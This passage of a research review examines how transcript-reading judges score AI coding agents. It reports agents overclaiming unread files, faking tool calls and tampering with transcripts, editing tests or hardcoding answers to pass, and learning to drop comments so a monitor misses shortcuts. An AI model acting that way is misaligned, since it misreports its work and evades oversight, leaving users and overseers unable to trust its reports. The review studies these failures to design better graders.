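Compulsory disclosure removes that suspicion. If a seller had tested, the law would have required them to disclose the result, so silence must mean there was no test. Buyers then have no reason to think the product worse than average, and the seller can safely skip the test.

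A full transcript shows the result of every test the agent runs, so it works like compulsory disclosure. If it contains no leap-day test, the judge can conclude that the agent isn't hiding a result. The 0.70 for an untested run is based on this reasoning, which is accurate as long as agents skip tests for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code.

As in the first example, testing and skipping tie in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019). The price a seller can expect after a test equals the price without one, because buyers draw correct inferences on average. If buyers could see which test the seller chose, the seller would be indifferent between tests, and would choose not to test if testing cost anything. Similarly, an agent that couldn't repair its code would do better to skip the test if the judge scored by probability and deducted a little for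 each extra step.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, compare a sender who gathers evidence in full view of the receiver with one who gathers it in private. In their model, the sender would like to promise not to look. The promise is believable when the receiver can watch, so the receiver learns nothing. If the receiver can't watch and evidence is easy enough to gather, the sender has too much to gain from looking in secret and revealing good news to keep the promise. The receiver never does worse when the sender gathers evidence in private, and sometimes does better.

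This doesn't mean developers should hide the transcript from the judge. In these models, a seller who publishes a good result can prove it, but an agent can write "all tests pass" in its final report without having run any, and a judge that reads only the report can't check. Escudé finds that when a sender can't prove news better than the receiver already expects, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender learns nothing and discloses nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender.

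Compulsory disclosure also doesn't stop all testing if sellers can use the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A firm that must publish what it learns can still use it to set a suitable price, so it tests if testing is cheap enough. Firms test more when they may keep bad results to themselves. An agent can similarly use a test result to repair its code, which raised the value of testing from 0.70 to 0.83 in the example.

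### Why silence deserves suspicion

A judge can restore the incentive to test by giving untested runs a lower score. That score has to be below 0.70 for the agent with average confidence that cannot repair its code, and below 0.52 for the doubtful agent. Even an agent that is certain its code is wrong would pass one test in five, so its expected score from testing is 0.29, and the judge would have to score untested runs below that to make it test.

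Such a low score can be accurate if agents skip the test because they doubt their own work, though it may look unfair to an agent that has nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have different beliefs about their own products, consumers who see a firm decline to test should infer that its product is more dangerous than average, even when disclosure is compulsory.

Suppose the agent accurately estimates its chance of being correct at 0.90 in 60% of runs and at 0.40 in the other 40%, so that 70% of the code works overall, as before. While the judge gives untested runs 0.70, the agent tests when it is confident and skips the test when it is doubtful. The code in untested runs then works only 40% of the time. If the judge takes this into account, it lowers the score for untested runs to 0.40, and the doubtful agent also does better by testing, which gives it an expected score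 of 0.52. Once the agent tests in every run, 0.92 and 0.13 are again the accurate scores for a pass and a failure.

Private doubts also weaken the case for relying on disclosure alone. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) cite an earlier result that compulsory disclosure leads to the best outcome when buyers and sellers start with the same information. They argue that this result no longer holds when owners know more about their assets than buyers do before investigating, as is often the case.

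### Where an agent differs from a seller

The argument depends on an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence that unravelling often doesn't happen in real markets. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and receivers weren't suspicious enough of those who stayed silent. A language-model judge must also detect the silence before it can draw a conclusion from it, and Fox and colleagues' clinical-note judges mostly failed to detect missing facts.

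Buyers in these models also adjust as sellers change their behaviour, but a judge with a fixed prompt doesn't. Its score of 0.70 for an untested run may be accurate when training begins and become too high as the agent learns to skip tests on its weaker code. Recalibrating the judge helps only while there are still untested runs. If lowering the score to 0.40 leads every agent to test, new data can't show whether 0.40 is still right. If someone then raises the score back to 0.70, the doubtful agent will again do better by skipping the test.

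An agent may have a legitimate reason for not running a test, such as having no network connection or no time left, and testing usually uses some resources. A transcript usually shows whether the agent has a test result, but it may not show why a test is missing. A judge that marks down every untested run will also mark down agents that had no way to test.

The transcript may also be less complete than compulsory disclosure requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, discover whether a firm has information it should have published. If an agent discards its error messages, the transcript shows the command but not the result. Unless the judge treats that command as suspicious, the agent escapes the penalty for the failure it concealed.

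In the simplest of these models, a seller's product also has only one quality to report, whereas code has endless inputs to test. An agent that suspects a defect may therefore choose an easy test. Suppose a test on ordinary dates catches only 10% of defects and never raises a false alarm. The doubtful agent's code would pass it 94% of the time. If the judge gives any passing test 0.92, the expected score is about 0.87 for running the easy test, compared with 0.70 for skipping and 0.52 for running the more demanding test. A judge that recognised how little the easy test proves would give a pass about 0.72. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers similarly choose pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass.

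Escudé shows that the temptation to skip a test can be removed when learning is free. In the arrangement that is best for the receiver, only conclusive good news is credible, so the sender gains nothing from a weaker finding and learns the full truth. Conclusive proof is seldom possible for code, but a judge could come closer to this arrangement by giving little credit for a pass on ordinary dates and much more for a pass on 29 February.

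## What the behaviour of trained agents shows

An agent trained with a judge that rewarded skipping tests would probably leave out checks that its work might fail and then write "all done". Agents from several developers do leave out work and report it as complete. But developers seldom publish the rewards they train with, and the same behaviour could come from rewards for speed, plain mistakes, chance or other causes. A few training experiments with known rewards give some idea of how much a finished model's behaviour can show about the rewards it was trained with.

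### Files that agents said they had read

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with their transcripts. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review and asks for a one-page brief, including an explanation of how it scoped the review. The five tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and draw up a software team's work plan from more than 500 documents.

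An overclaim is a final report in which the agent claims to have done work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the brief. A file counts as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool output. This test is generous, because an agent can meet it after reading almost none of the file. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's report alongside the lists of opened and unopened files and classified the agent's claims.

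Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted into the model's context window. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, a total of 80.4%. Across models, this combined rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 mostly didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted it or claimed to have read everything.

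These rates don't carry over to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

An unopened file resembles a test the agent never ran, because any problems in it don't appear in the transcript, but the incentives differ. A bug in the billing service is the user's, and the agent's job is to find it, so opening the file can't expose a fault in the agent's own work. Agents are therefore more likely to have skipped files to save effort than to avoid failures. OverclaimBench is more informative about how agents report gaps in their work than about why they leave them.

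### What the incomplete reviews missed

Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects, such as code that stored and returned full payment-card numbers, in each set of files. The table groups the runs by what the agent did and what it reported.

| Review and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
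| Left files unopened, said nothing about it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. They probably never saw the evidence for most of the defects they missed. Across the benchmark, agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% when at least one of those lines was missing.

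The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. Their reviews found 23% of them, compared with 42% for reviews that falsely claimed to be complete. A judge that knew where the defects were and ignored the report's wording would therefore give the honest reviews the lowest scores on average. Training on these accurate scores could discourage admissions even if the judge did not penalise them. Part of the difference comes from the proof review, where admissions were common and defects were hard to find. Training that compares attempts at the same task would remove that part.

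### Two explanations for the overclaims

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an evaluator may rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims full coverage. Training on those ratings would then penalise disclosure. Advani's false-success study lends the idea some support, since two judges changed some of their verdicts when a false claim replaced an admission, but it doesn't show that the developers of these twelve models trained them with such judges.

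The other explanation, goal misgeneralisation, doesn't require a biased judge. Suppose the training tasks were easy enough for the agent to finish every time. Every report of complete work was then true, so an agent that had learned only to claim completion would have behaved exactly like one that had learned to do the work. The difference would appear later, on a longer task where doing the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it doesn't. This could happen to a coding agent if every parser it wrote in training had handled leap days, so that it never had a failed test to report.

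Both explanations predict the same reports in OverclaimBench. To separate them, researchers would need to know how often the training runs contained unfinished work, and how the graders scored those runs when the agent admitted the work was unfinished and when it did not.

Some false reports may also begin with a misreading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, didn't mention the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers think the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but they call this an interpretation. A coding agent could similarly describe the leap-year rule it expected to find in its parser and miss that the code always gives February 28 days.

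Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a broader view in a 2026 post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. As Smyth and colleagues summarise it, frontier agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" rather than actual success or honesty. Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking. His claim is an observer's judgement about what drives the agents, while OverclaimBench measures only what they did and reported. Smyth and colleagues also thank Greenblatt for discussions that helped to shape their work, so the two sources are not fully independent.

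There is more direct evidence that agents sometimes take a reader of the transcript into account. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident during an OpenAI evaluation. Agents broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to game the evaluation's scorer. Those that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent has a reason to fake a tool result only if it expects the real one to count against it. The incident doesn't show where the agents got that expectation, which could have come from the evaluation itself.

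### OpenAI's explanation of o3

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI, in a partial account of its training, attributes its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says more generally that reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task because doing so earns a high reward in training.

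In the evidence here, this is the closest a developer comes to saying that its graders taught a model to hide failures. It supports the idea that training can reward the appearance of success. It doesn't show whether the graders read whole transcripts or only final replies, and graders that read only the replies could have produced the same result. It also doesn't show how they scored an attempt in which the agent found a failure and reported it.

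Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI's remedy was to train the model on tasks that cannot be completed and reward it for admitting failure. Egypt Independent also reported that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to be honest when it couldn't do a task or when an image was missing.

OpenAI tested this by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. These are the company's own figures, and the two models differ in many ways besides the remedy.

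The GPT-5.6 models came out after that intervention, and on OverclaimBench they misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The benchmark didn't include o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the intervention, so we can't tell whether the rate would have been higher or lower without it.

The tasks also differ. OpenAI rewarded admissions on tasks that the model could not complete, whereas every OverclaimBench task was feasible. A model can learn to report that an image is missing without learning to report that it left 40 files unopened. The 93.6% also includes reports that didn't mention the gap. The GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, compared with 65.1% for the three Claude models. They did worse overall because they much more often left the gap out of their reports. A remedy aimed at false statements could reduce them without reducing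 these omissions, though the benchmark can't show that this happened.

### Training without a reward for honesty

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, examined what happens to honest reports when the reward depends only on the answer. In their main task, Countdown, a model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions and giving no reward for admitting failure.

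Across 20 repeats of the training, the final models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test problems but admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The contrast was even larger in a second model family, OLMo, where admission rates ranged from 7.2% to 90.3%.

Honesty did not fall consistently. The average admission rate was 67.7% at the start and 62.8% after training, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below it. This happened even though the training procedure assigns negative credit to admissions. Like the procedure for the satellite-image agents, it credits each attempt by comparing its reward with the group's average. Admissions occur only in failed attempts, so they receive negative credit in any group that also contains a success. This happened in all 517 relevant groups in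 the experiments.

Once the model has written a wrong answer, however, its reward is 0 whether it then admits the failure, says nothing or claims success. All three endings get the same negative credit, so the reward doesn't directly favour a false claim over an admission. Training could still encourage false claims indirectly, if confident wording learned in successful attempts carries over to failed ones.

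Feng and colleagues found some evidence that this negative credit has an effect. In three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average when they exempted the words of the admission from negative credit. But larger follow-ups did not show that this exemption reliably made runs more alike, and removing negative credit for failures altogether still left large differences between runs.

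Tiny rounding differences during training were enough to change the admission rate. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the random seed and the data and changed only how the software divided each batch of work. The training would have been identical with exact arithmetic, but the rounding differed. Across six such settings, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%.

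The same thing happened with a harmless phrase. When the starting model sometimes wrote "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to do so, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses after further training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, 19 of 20 trained models still followed the rule perfectly after training. Admissions therefore seem to drift because training doesn't determine whether the model makes them, which can also happen with behaviour unrelated to failure.

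One dishonest model is therefore weak evidence of a biased judge. If a model admits only a quarter of its failures, that alone doesn't show that training penalised admissions, because another run with the same reward might have produced a model that admitted nine in ten. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the OverclaimBench results, where all twelve models misled in most of their incomplete runs. If admission rates had drifted at random from a high starting level, some of the models should have stayed mostly honest. This argument is limited because several of the models come from the same families and their starting levels are unknown.

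The training experiments also used small models on short puzzles. Admission rates still varied widely in 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight with a 32-billion-parameter model, but so did solve rates. Smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large spread. None of these experiments had a judge that read the admission. If a judge gives a failed run 0.30 for reporting "all done" and 0.05 for reporting "leap days still fail", as in the earlier made-up case, the false claim earns more reward, and training would push towards it in every run.

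### Keeping the model close to where it started

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve the admissions without rewarding them. They added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a method they call reference anchoring. Their main version applies only to failed attempts in the correct format. In simplified form, training maximises

$$R - \beta F D$$

where *F* is 1 for such an attempt and 0 for any other, *D* measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* is 0.04. The penalty covers the whole failed attempt, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

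For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. The average admission rate stayed about the same, and the model solved somewhat fewer problems. Slower learning accounted for part of this drop in spread. An unanchored model with the same average solve rate had a standard deviation of 0.139, and the anchored model's was about a third lower than that. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a network, the spread fell to about 30% of its former level and the solve rate fell by about 8 points.

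The 7-billion-parameter model did better. Across 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it didn't mention fell from 21% to 2%. By these figures, the admission rate rose from about 52% to 84%. The solve rate on the test problems also rose by 6.9 points, but Feng and colleagues don't treat results from one model on one task as evidence that anchoring doesn't reduce performance in larger models.

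Anchoring only the failed reasoning roughly halved the spread, but anchoring only the end of the response, where the admission appears, did not detectably reduce it. In a separate test, inserting the paragraph break that had preceded admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that a verifier had rejected the answer did not further improve consistency. A model may therefore see evidence that it failed and still not reliably report the failure honestly, much as an agent might see the leap-day error and still write "all done".

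Anchoring can only preserve honesty that the starting model already has. Training could instead reward confessions directly, but Feng and colleagues found that this can't reinforce admissions the model no longer makes.

### When hiding a failure still pays

In the Countdown experiments, a false claim couldn't get a wrong answer rewarded. A coding agent may be able to get wrong code rewarded, because it can weaken the test that the code fails. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes code, sees the test results and revises its work for up to three turns. The agent can fix the program or take a shortcut, such as changing the test or printing the expected answers to the visible cases.

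When the reward depended only on passing the visible tests, between 82% and 91% of passes on held-out problems came from shortcuts. Honest passes made up only 5% to 8% of all attempts. Jiang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty based on a monitor's suspicion:

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

*R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, *ψ* is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If the monitor gives a successful shortcut the score *ψ<sub>s</sub>* and an honest failure the score *ψ<sub>h</sub>*, the shortcut still earns more when

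$$\lambda(\psi_s - \psi_h) < 1$$

When *λ* is 0.5, the shortcut still gets a reward of 0.5 even with a perfect monitor, while the honest failure gets 0. When *λ* is 10, the shortcut gets −9.

One monitor reads the agent's internal activations while it writes the code. Another, called a self-report probe, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" after the agent finishes, and reads the activations at that point. The agent never reports on its own work, despite the probe's name, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when training penalises an honest report. The table shows the share of passes that came from shortcuts in one set of training runs.

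| Penalty weight *λ* | Monitor of code writing | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Strong penalties didn't stop the agent from solving problems honestly. With either monitor, honest passes rose to roughly 27% to 33% of attempts. But the penalty is proportional to the monitor's suspicion score, so it also lowers the reward for any honest run scored above zero. With *λ* at 10, an honest failure with a score of 0.05 loses 0.5, half the reward for a pass.

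Some evidence suggests that monitors are most likely to wrongly flag honest work when it fails. Jiang and colleagues applied several monitors to new runs in which the agent could edit the tests but the prompt no longer told it to pass "by any means necessary". The monitors flagged between 1.5% and 3.0% of the honest runs, and almost all of those they flagged had produced wrong code. But only 22% of all the runs passed the visible tests, so many of the flagged honest runs were bound to be failures anyway.

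A monitor based only on the words in the files worked poorly when it was used to set the penalty. By step 240 of training, the agent had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the monitor scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. Cheating returned to 46% of passes. An agent trained against a transcript-reading judge could similarly learn to produce a cleaner transcript without doing better work.

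These experiments show that training can favour hiding a failure over leaving it visible when hiding it earns a higher reward. They don't show whether agents learn to avoid looking for failures, because the environment runs the visible tests whether or not the agent chooses to.

### Agents that ran the check and ignored it

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can choose what to check. Its benchmark has 64 software and research tasks in which the user states only part of what the work requires. In one example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through already, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. An agent can discover such requirements by reading records, replaying past cases or running experiments. It can submit its work up to four times, and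 after each failed submission a simulated user describes a problem caused by the work.

The researchers examined 100 failed episodes from twelve models and assigned each one a main cause. In 21 episodes, the agent ran a replay that printed the violation but never submitted an edit to fix it. Only five episodes failed mainly because the agent never produced the decisive check. The other causes included following a rule the agent had invented instead of a documented one (25 episodes), fixing the reported case but not the rule behind it (11), and collapses such as repeating calls or running out of room (24).

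In the sample of failed episodes, ignored evidence was the main cause of failure four times as often as a missing check. This counts against the idea that agents have learned not to look. An agent that avoids evidence of its own failures should seldom run the checks that expose them and should fail more often as a result, so such agents should be common among failed episodes.

The comparison has weaknesses. Agents had instructions to inspect the project and run experiments, which may have overridden a habit of skipping checks. Only one main cause was recorded per episode, so an agent that invented its own rule may also have skipped a check that would have proved the rule wrong. Nobody had told the agent about the missing requirement, so it may not have recognised the printed violation as a failure, since a double charge in a replay is less obvious than a leap-day test that ends in an error.

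Agents responded when the user pointed out a problem. After the first submission, the eight strongest models met between 37.0% and 58.7% of the reported requirements by the next submission, but at most 17.6% of the remaining ones before anyone mentioned them. This gap could reflect reluctance to search for failures, or finding an unstated requirement may be harder than fixing a named problem.

The difference between software and research tasks fits that simpler explanation better. Liu and colleagues note that an agent usually discovers a missed software requirement when it runs something, but has to read the records to find a missed research requirement. On their first submission, the strongest models earned 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on the software tasks, compared with 30% to 66% on the research tasks. If the agents had learned to avoid failed tests, they should have gained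 less from problems that running the code would expose.

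## Grading designs that change the comparison

A developer can reduce the revealed-failure penalty without knowing its size by changing what the grader counts, what it can run or what it ignores. The four date-parser runs show how each change affects the scores.

### Requiring named checks

A rubric can name the tests an agent must run and count a skipped test as an unmet criterion. Suppose the rubric for the date parser gives equal weight to running the leap-day test and to having it pass on its last run. The untested run scores 0, the failed-test run 0.5, and the repaired and passed runs 1 each. The repair penalty is zero, and the revealed-failure penalty is −0.5, which means an agent scores higher by running the test than by skipping it, even if the test fails.

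A small change to the wording of the second criterion undoes much of this. The last column of the table shows the scores if that criterion is that no test failed at any point.

| Run | Second criterion: last leap-day test passed | Second criterion: no test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failed-test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repaired | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 1 |

With that wording, an agent that fixed its code scores no higher than one that left it broken.

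The best evidence for naming required checks in the grading criteria is Mohammadi's step-checking judge, which had a written procedure and flagged every skipped eligibility check. If such a criterion carries enough weight, it also lowers the score of an untested run enough that skipping the test no longer benefits the agent. This approach requires someone to know which checks to name.

A developer who has runs with known outcomes can have a language model write the grading criteria. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* tries this on customer-service runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. The judge first scores a few runs with a general hand-written rubric. A model then receives the runs the judge got wrong, with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence the judge should have noticed.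 After several rounds, the researchers keep the version whose scores best match the true outcomes on a separate set of runs.

The researchers used one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, as both agent and judge. Of the 62 test runs, 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of these with the original rubric and 6 with the new one. The researchers describe this as a reduction of roughly half, but it is a third, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. With either rubric, the judge also marked 8 of the 10 successful runs as failures, so marking every run as a failure would have been more accurate. On a second benchmark, a simulated online shop, the judge passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the original rubric and 22 with the new one.

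In one of the three runs, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount and the agent reported a successful booking. In another, the agent described the savings from a downgrade that it never carried out. In the third, it promised a customer a certificate without verifying the order. Under the original rubric, the judge gave all three at least 0.85. The new rubric caught one failure that appeared in the transcript and two steps that were missing from it. Induced criteria can therefore cover both kinds of failure, but three runs can't show which kind the judge penalises more.

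The new rubric may also penalise repairs. It counts repeated lookups and failed attempts as signs of failure, and it lowers the score for any tool error. An agent that mistypes an order number, sees the error and corrects it could lose credit. Of the 85 runs that shaped the rubric, 73 had failed, and tool errors were probably common in those runs whether or not the errors caused the failures. When the researchers deleted the criterion on tool errors, the judge passed 5 failed runs instead of 6, so the criterion did not help on this test set. Because the rubric is ordinary text, a developer can find such a rule and remove it.

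An agent can also satisfy a list of checks without learning anything from them. For example, it could write a leap-day test that calls the parser but never checks the answer, so the test passes whatever the parser returns. A criterion that requires the transcript to show the parser's answer for 29 February is harder to satisfy this way, but models can learn in training to exploit other weaknesses in a judge that only reads. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages, with judges that scored them from the source code and fixed screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

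### Letting the judge run the tests

If the judge runs the leap-day test itself, it no longer presumes that the untested run would pass, so that run's score falls to the level of the failed-test run's. The repaired and passed runs both keep a high score.

The Qwen Team did something similar for web pages. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a judge scores recordings of the result along with the code. With this judge, code length stayed stable in training and the models scored higher on tests than with the judges that used fixed screenshots. The team also had the judge pick the best of four pages for each request and trained a model on the winners. That model's score on an internal benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84.

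*AJ-Bench* measures how much tools improve a judge's verdicts, using 155 tasks and 516 agent runs. The agents searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents on screen. For everything except the web searches, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the environment as the agent left it, so the judge can inspect it.

With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Without tools, both scored below the roughly 67 that a judge would get by calling every run a success on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one set of database tasks, perhaps because the database transcripts already showed most of what the judge needed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest judge without tools, scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with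 tools.

These figures show that tools make verdicts more accurate, but not how much they reduce the revealed-failure penalty. The benchmark doesn't separate failed runs where the agent saw the failure from those where it didn't.

A judge with tools is also an agent, so it too can fail to look for problems. When the Qwen Team built an evaluator for whole software projects, it often read the code without running anything and passed incorrect programs that looked right. Telling it to run tests helped, but it then tested individual functions and missed projects that didn't work as a whole. It sometimes repaired the agent's code before grading it, reused tests the agent had left behind, or explained away a failed test. If it did any of these things when grading the date parser, the untested run could keep its undeserved score.

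The team revised the instructions several times and checked the evaluator against existing test suites for 104 projects, with up to four attempts at each. The evaluator chose the attempt with the best test results in 57.9% of projects with the first revision and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth revision with more detailed rules lowered this to 59.6%, which suggests avoiding very long rubrics. The average gap in test score between the chosen attempt and the best one did not shrink between the first and fourth revisions (0.086 and 0.089, where 1 is a perfect score). Training on data the evaluator selected still worked better than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data.

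### A judge that finds the evidence and overrules it

Even a judge that runs the right test can reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied confirmation bias in judges that use tools. They gave four models the tools to inspect finished work from five datasets, three of them from *AJ-Bench*. Each judge scored a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then scored the run three more times, now with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict.

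When the judge's original verdict was correct, the note was false, and it led the judge to reverse up to 40% of these correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived correctly, then failed the run because the expert had said it was a failure.

Other models compared the judges' work with and without the note to find out what had gone wrong. In 75% of the harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often invented a reason or stopped investigating too soon.

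A judge that stops checking too soon can miss failures, just as an agent that never tests its work can. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows instead. When the judge had no note about whether the work was finished, it made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When it was given a note that the work was finished, it made 11 calls, never counted those rows and rated the work 95% complete.

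Brown and colleagues used a reviewer's opinion, so their figures may not apply to an error message from the agent's own test. But an old failure could mislead a judge in a similar way. The judge might run the leap-day test on the repaired parser, see it pass, and still mark the run down because the test had failed earlier. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the transcripts contained passing tests the agent had run. The researchers suggest that such tests may make it harder to persuade a judge that the work failed, but they also note that the judges may have seen this benchmark in training.

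The false claim also moved verdicts when the researchers placed it among the agent's messages in the middle of the transcript, though about half as much as when they put it in the judge's instructions.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews, the share of correct verdicts it reversed fell from 18% to 5%. The warning also made the judge ignore good advice more often, and the share of wrong verdicts that the note led it to correct fell from 30% to 12%. A developer could instead have the judge run its tests and record the results before it reads the transcript, although this study didn't try that.

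### Scoring the report separately

In the earlier made-up example, the revealed-failure penalty of 0.65 was 0.40 for the error message in the transcript plus 0.25 for the admission in the final report. A developer can remove the 0.25 by scoring the work and the report separately. The grader of the work doesn't see the report, and the grader of the report checks only whether it is true. When a run with a failed test ends with "leap days still fail", its work score rises to match that of the same run ending with "all done", and its report gets a higher honesty score. The 0.40 remains unless the developer also changes how the judge scores the work.

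In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a GPT-5 model in this way. After the model answered, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a full account of how well it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer. The researchers tested the model in new situations that could lead it to invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit a flawed reward. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

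In Feng and colleagues' number puzzles, an admission of failure received the same negative credit as the failed attempt. If training instead applies the task reward only to the work and the honesty reward only to the report, an honest report of a failure can earn full credit. The model can't raise its task reward by lying in the report, because the grader of the work never reads the report.

Like reference anchoring, this method works only if the model makes some admissions. Asking for a report may prompt them. Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that agents asked for a final report disclosed far more about their shortcuts than agents that weren't asked.

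The grader of the report also needs accurate information about whether the code works. If the grader has only the transcript, its honesty score can again favour an agent that never looked for the failure. The table compares a transcript-only grader with one that runs the leap-day test on the finished code. A score of 1 means that the grader considers the report honest.

| Run | Final report | Grader reads the transcript | Grader runs the test |
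|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | "All done" | 1 | 0 |
| Untested | "I haven't tried leap days" | 1 | 1 |
| Failed-test | "All done" | 0 | 0 |
| Failed-test | "Leap days still fail" | 1 | 1 |

Grading the finished work again exposes the false "all done" in both runs, whether the agent lied or was merely wrong.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* proposes a program that searches the agent's closing message for a claim of success and reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. If the agent claimed success and the new grade shows a failure, the program records a false claim but leaves the task score unchanged. If the grader can't run again, the program reaches no conclusion. Using the new grade instead of the recorded one keeps a mistake in the original grading from counting against the agent.

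The researchers applied the check to five agents on 97 long professional tasks. It confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other agents in between. A model judge then looked for a concrete defect behind each claim, such as a missing file. It found a defect behind 15 of Opus's 17 claims but only 26 of Sonnet's 55. The other false claims were milder, such as a claim that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures fell short.

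This was an audit of finished runs, so it doesn't show how agents would respond if the result were used as a reward. One likely response is to claim less, since the program flags only claims of success. An agent could avoid being flagged by not mentioning the outcome in its closing message, much as the GPT-5.6 models often didn't mention gaps in their reviews. A developer would need to require agents to state what they tested and what they did not.

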